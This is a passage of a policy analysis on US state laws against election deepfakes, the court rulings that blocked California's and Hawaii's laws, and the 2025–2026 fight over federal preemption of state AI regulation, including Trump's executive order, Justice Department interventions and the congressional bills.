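Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 but left part of its audio rules in place. He accepted that deepfakes pose a significant risk but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel." In August 2025 he blocked it permanently, writing that California "cannot pre-emptively sterilize political content." The state appealed that September, according to Ballotpedia.

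In a separate ruling in August 2025, Mendez stopped California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. That law required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material. He relied on a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post, and did not decide the free speech question. The ruling therefore has little bearing on laws aimed at the people who make deepfakes.

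Hawaii's defeat may worry other states more than California's, because Hawaii's law already allowed deepfakes with a label. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) attributes both states' losses to a failure to exempt satire. That explanation is too simple for California, where Mendez objected to the law's whole breadth, but it identifies a flaw that other legislatures can fix. MultiState finds that many laws already exempt satire explicitly or cover only material that a reasonable person would believe.

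In 2026, Hawaii replaced its law with one against using deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. The new law is closer to the laws on sexual images than the old one was. Consent is easier to prove than deception, but satirists rarely ask their targets for permission, so it too could face the same objection.

Powers Gardner and Cleland think legislators should punish specific deceptions instead of writing laws about AI. They argue that a narrow definition of the technology lets a liar switch tools, while a broad one could cover ordinary photo editing. Their criticism applies well to Wisconsin's law but poorly to the bans in Texas and Minnesota. Larkin found that those bans and New York's law don't specify a particular tool.

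Disclosure laws have drawn fewer lawsuits than bans and may be safer in court. According to *AI and Elections*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, most states had seen no challenge to their disclosure laws. But Daniel Schiff, a Purdue professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, said in Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) that research suggests disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading voters. If he is right, disclosure laws may help candidates less than bans would, even if they are more likely to survive in court.

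### The 2026 counts and the midterms

Articles about the 2026 midterms put the number of states with election deepfake laws at either 29 or 31. Both figures come from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Thirty-one states have enacted such laws, but courts have permanently blocked those in California and Hawaii, leaving 29 states with laws in effect.

California has a separate law, AB 2355, that requires political committees to label ads generated or substantially altered with AI. Kohls's suit challenged AB 2839 and AB 2655, so the count of 29 doesn't mean that campaigns in California can skip the label.

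Ballotpedia counted 33 states with political deepfake laws in July 2026. That count appears to include Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. Ballotpedia may also define these laws slightly differently from NCSL. Reuters reported 28 states in March 2026, before Maryland and Louisiana acted. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in 2024 over free speech concerns, but the state enacted a disclosure law in June 2026.

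The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads through October 11, backed by $137 million, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Enforcement was limited. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, described a criminal complaint and several warning letters about a month before the vote, but no charges, fines or court orders.

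A police complaint by Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, tested Texas's deepfake ban. She objected to AI-made ads from the incumbent, Dan Patrick, that showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas." Patrick's campaign called the ads obvious parody and later removed them.

Leggio (2026) reported the complaint in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* on September 21, six weeks before Election Day. Goodwin therefore had to argue that the law's 30-day period is counted back from the start of early voting. Her reading makes practical sense because a deepfake can mislead early voters too, but the law refers to an election and does not mention early voting. Patrick's parody defense also bears on whether there was intent to deceive, which the law requires.

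In Wisconsin, Representative Derrick Van Orden posted an AI-made video in which Rebecca Cooke, his Democratic opponent for Congress, appeared to promise corruption. Her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, and he responded with another AI-made video, of a duck shouting "cease and desist." Wisconsin's law sets a $1,000 fine, which is unlikely to deter a congressional campaign. In North Carolina, Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to her opponent, state senator Michael Lee, although the state has no law against AI in campaign ads.

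Goldberg's work suggests why candidates send letters more often than they win court orders. A candidate needs an injunction before the ad does its damage, but must usually ask for one before the two sides have exchanged evidence. Waiting for proof of the ad maker's intent could take the case past Election Day. Local candidates, who have the least money for lawyers, are also the least likely to have reporters who can correct a fake.

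## Who may regulate AI: the fight over federal preemption

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes two forms. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that the statute supersedes state law, or an agency does the same in a regulation that Congress authorized. In implied preemption, a court infers it from the structure and purpose of a federal law, for example because a state rule obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

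Neither form of preemption blocks a state law automatically. A company can raise preemption in its defense when a state tries to enforce a law against it, or it can sue the responsible state official in advance. The federal government can join such a case or bring its own. Until a judge rules against the state, companies have to keep obeying its law.

Congress could use this power to write national AI rules and forbid states to add their own. It could also pass a moratorium, which would bar states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years without replacing them. A president can do neither by executive order. An order can direct agencies to sue states, attach conditions to grants or use powers they already have, but it doesn't release any company from a state law.

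### Two defeats in Congress, then an order

By May 2025 House Republicans were proposing a moratorium on state AI regulation, and in June Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to put a ten-year version into the Senate's budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

That margin is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption in general than it looks. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, but Cruz, Marsha Blackburn, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have all since worked on bills that would override state AI laws.

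Supporters again failed to pass preemption, this time through the annual defense policy bill, despite heavy pressure from Trump and the technology industry. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reports that some Republican governors and populist conservatives saw the White House's approach as a giveaway to AI companies at the expense of states' rights.

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. Its official text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.

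States on that list would lose money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which expands internet access, but only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs." The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard after Commerce published its list.

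Two White House advisers also had to draft legislation for Congress. Their draft could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law.

### How Stateline reported the order

In her Stateline story of December 12, Fitzgerald wrongly applied the order's exceptions to the task force, so a legislator with a bill on children and chatbots could have concluded that it was safe from a federal lawsuit. Levy (2026) reports in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that the White House promised to leave alone state laws that protect children and consumers, but it could drop that promise more easily than a limit written into the order.

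In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a case between other parties. Minnesota's ban is close enough to a child safety law, though not purely one, that legislators should not rely on the exceptions as Fitzgerald described them.

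Her choice of sources was better. The seven people she quoted divide more by interest than by party. All three state legislators opposed the order: Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and two Democrats, Liz Larson of South Dakota and Brianna Titone of Colorado. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the order was meant to "chill" oversight. Trump, Lekas (the trade association official from her March story) and Amy Bos of NetChoice, another technology trade group, were on the other side. Fitzgerald reported that the industry had lobbied for the order.

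She quoted no independent constitutional lawyer and no state attorney general, though attorneys general would have to defend these laws in court. She also found no state legislator who wanted the federal government to take over, though some did, including Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of Florida's House, who took that position in 2026.

The letter from 280 state lawmakers, which Guffey and Larson wrote, opposed legislation in Congress, as Fitzgerald correctly reported. Readers could easily mistake it for a response to the order because the story is about the order. The Verge Today's *State lawmakers beg Congress to let them keep regulating AI*, an unofficial copy of an item from The Verge, quotes the signers' "strong opposition" to preemption in a must-pass bill, presumably the defense bill. The letter is good evidence that legislators in both parties wanted to keep their powers, but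 it doesn't show what they thought of Trump's lawsuits or funding conditions.

Fitzgerald also left out the 99–1 vote, the March deadline and the instructions to the FTC. In his story on the signing, Fischler reported that Commerce had three months to review state laws. He also said plainly that the order was a major departure from the usual division of power between Washington and the states. But he didn't mention the broadband money, which later influenced several legislatures. The only outside critic in his story, from Food & Water Watch, objected mainly to data centers. The two stories work best together, although neither mentions the FTC's role.

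### Would the order overrule South Dakota's deepfake law?

Larson wrote South Dakota's law on election deepfakes. Fitzgerald paraphrased her as saying that Trump's order would overrule the efforts of South Dakota and of states with broader AI laws, such as California and Colorado.

The order's text doesn't support that. The only state law it names is Colorado's, and it doesn't cancel any. To defeat South Dakota's law, the Justice Department would have to sue and win, or Commerce could put the law on its list and hope that the threat to broadband money would persuade legislators to repeal it.

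An official could argue that South Dakota's law belongs on the list. Commerce must include laws that may force AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and South Dakota requires a label on certain deepfakes. The order doesn't define "deployer," so an official could argue that the word covers a campaign using AI to make an ad. But this case for listing the law is the familiar free speech objection to election deepfake laws, which anyone with standing could raise in court without the order.

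Larson had more reason to worry about Congress than about the executive order. Election deepfakes are not among the subjects the White House had to leave out of its legislative proposal, so a federal statute could have covered them. An executive order can't overrule a state law, but readers learn this only near the middle of the story, from Titone. Fitzgerald would have helped them by saying so right after Larson's claim.

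### The arguments on both sides

Lekas told Fitzgerald that a patchwork of different state rules, all of which a company must meet at once, would be "very hard for innovation." According to the order, start-ups have the most trouble complying. This is a reasonable worry, but MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that most state AI laws place no substantial burden on companies. Where states do contradict each other, as on therapy chatbots, a common national rule would solve the problem, whereas a moratorium would remove the protections along with the contradiction.

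The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, wants a federal "floor" of protections that states could exceed. This would address the worry about people in states with weak laws, but companies would still face different rules above the floor, so it wouldn't satisfy Lekas.

Trump's main argument was competition with China. He said AI companies could not succeed if they had to go to 50 different sources for approval. That misdescribes the laws in question. California's frontier model law, for instance, doesn't require developers to get the state's permission to release a model. Trump also said at the signing that the United States was "winning by a lot," which counts against the claim that state laws were holding it back. His supporters could fairly reply that the most demanding laws had not yet taken effect, so America's lead was not evidence that they would be harmless.

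The order's constitutional argument is that some states regulate beyond their borders. Courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as forbidding states to unduly restrict trade between states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Ropes & Gray thinks this would be a hard case to win. The Supreme Court recently held that effects outside a state don't by themselves invalidate its law, and most AI laws don't favor local companies over outsiders. A state could also argue that a company need only change what it offers within that state. That may be easy for a chatbot's features but much harder for rules on how a developer trains a model, since the same model serves the whole country.

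Opponents of preemption appeal to a legislator's duty to constituents. Guffey told Fitzgerald that he agreed about not overregulating but didn't think the federal government had the right to stop him from protecting people in his district. He also complained that the law treats AI as a service, and said that if it were a product, companies could recall it and fix it. His objection is strong against the order but only political against an act of Congress, because Congress can take over the regulation of interstate business if it chooses.

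Larson argued that it was "irresponsible" to wipe out state laws without offering a federal alternative. This is the best argument against a moratorium, but it is much weaker against a bill that contains federal safety rules, because the question is then whether those rules are good enough.

She also said that preemption would stop states from learning by experience. Colorado's history partly supports this argument. Legislators there rethought their law, but they did so before anyone could find out whether it reduced discrimination. The states that copied California's and New York's chatbot laws didn't wait for results either. States are trying different things, but the rest of the country can't learn much until somebody measures the effects.

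### Titone's prediction

Titone called the order "a bunch of hot air" that "doesn't have any teeth," because a president has no authority to supersede state law. She was right about the law, but lawsuits and threats to funding can change what a state does without superseding its laws.

For several months, the agencies' delays suggested she was right. WLF (2026), a Washington Legal Foundation commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by creating the litigation task force on January 9. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) described in November what appears to be a separate task force, which coordinates enforcement in cases involving AI. Commerce missed its March deadline, and by June 22 it had published neither its list of onerous laws nor its notice about broadband money. Jung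 supports federal preemption, so he had no reason to exaggerate the delays.

xAI sued Colorado over Titone's law on April 9, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation. Levy's June article for the Associated Press says the White House had given no indication of going to court over a state AI law. That is hard to reconcile with the April filing, because the government had already gone to court, though it had not filed a suit of its own.

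The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. In its view, the law forced companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department could have made that argument without the December order.

Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27. The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, so Jung is too generous in calling this a win for the task force. LexBlog reports that the attorney general cited the legislature's plan to rewrite the law, and that Governor Polis had been inviting changes since he signed it in 2024.

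The rewrite passed in May. It dropped the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). State Senator Robert Rodriguez was one of its sponsors. He and Titone had told Stateline in December that they would continue their work. The federal government probably influenced the details and timing more than the decision to revise the law. The lawsuit still affects the new law, because the pause covers it too and will last until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to LawFuel.

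Money and political pressure had clearer effects elsewhere. MultiState reports that the threat to broadband funding led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026, even though Commerce had not named any onerous laws. In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill could point to $900 million in federal broadband money, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Commerce's delay may have made the threat more effective, because states could not be sure which bills would put them on the list.

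Tennessee is the clearest case of White House intervention in a state AI bill. On March 24 Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, told a committee that his bill on frontier models and companion chatbots was "dear to my heart." Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment removing the frontier model rules. In Utah, a bill modeled on New York's and California's laws stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed." Florida's House declined to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights.

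Fitzgerald had named Missouri, Utah and Florida among the Republican-led states pressing ahead. Her headline, that states would keep pushing AI laws, was right for the country as a whole, and legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois passed its frontier model bill almost unanimously. But the order and the White House's lobbying stopped or weakened some bills, mostly where Republicans had reason not to oppose the president. Titone's prediction was much more accurate in Democratic states, apart from her own.

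### The FTC's proposal

The FTC published its proposed policy in July 2026, about four months late. Robbie Sequeira covered it for Stateline in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The agency argues that a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers an AI system toward ideological goals they didn't ask for. On that reading, a state law requiring such steering would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

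The FTC's argument is weakest in its reliance on the word "secretly." A company that tells users it adjusts its system to comply with a state's discrimination law can obey both the state and the FTC, so the two do not directly conflict. In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects states to make this argument, but adds that the FTC could respond that such laws still obstruct its work because the adjustments are hard to disclose fully. In its comment on the proposal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) rejects the whole approach and argues that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

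Sequeira quoted Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, who called the proposal "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption." Kenney's description of federal policy is more precise than anything in the December story. Sequeira also asked the FTC which state or city laws it thought broke federal law, and got no answer. But he reported that Colorado had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination and didn't mention that the FTC also objects to the replacement, so readers could easily conclude that the agency was attacking a law that no longer existed.

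### The bills of 2026

The order could not preempt state laws, which only Congress can do. In March 2026, the White House released its framework for legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits, override state laws on their liability and create no new regulatory agency. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill the same month that would preempt conflicting state laws.

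In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower bargain, the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still regulate how people use AI after its release.

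Among the laws in Stateline's stories, South Dakota's deepfake law should survive under this distinction because it concerns what people publish. So should rules on AI in schools and police reports. California's frontier model law would be at serious risk of preemption because it regulates the companies that build the models. Chatbot laws could survive or be preempted, depending on whether a court thought a required safeguard governed the finished service or the training of the model behind it.

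The draft still met resistance. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that state lawmakers sent Congress a second letter, this time against the three-year preemption. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an AI safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Larson's complaint about a missing federal alternative no longer applied, and the dispute was now about whether the alternative was strong enough.

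By September, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating a tougher Senate bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published any text, so it was unclear which ones. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive regulatory framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). People can want federal rules and still want to keep state ones, and the two letters from state legislators show how important that distinction is.

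States Newsroom's *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (September 28, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act before the midterms. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs.

In the meantime, state officials could use existing laws. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would leave laws of general application intact, so states could probably keep bringing cases like these even if it passed.
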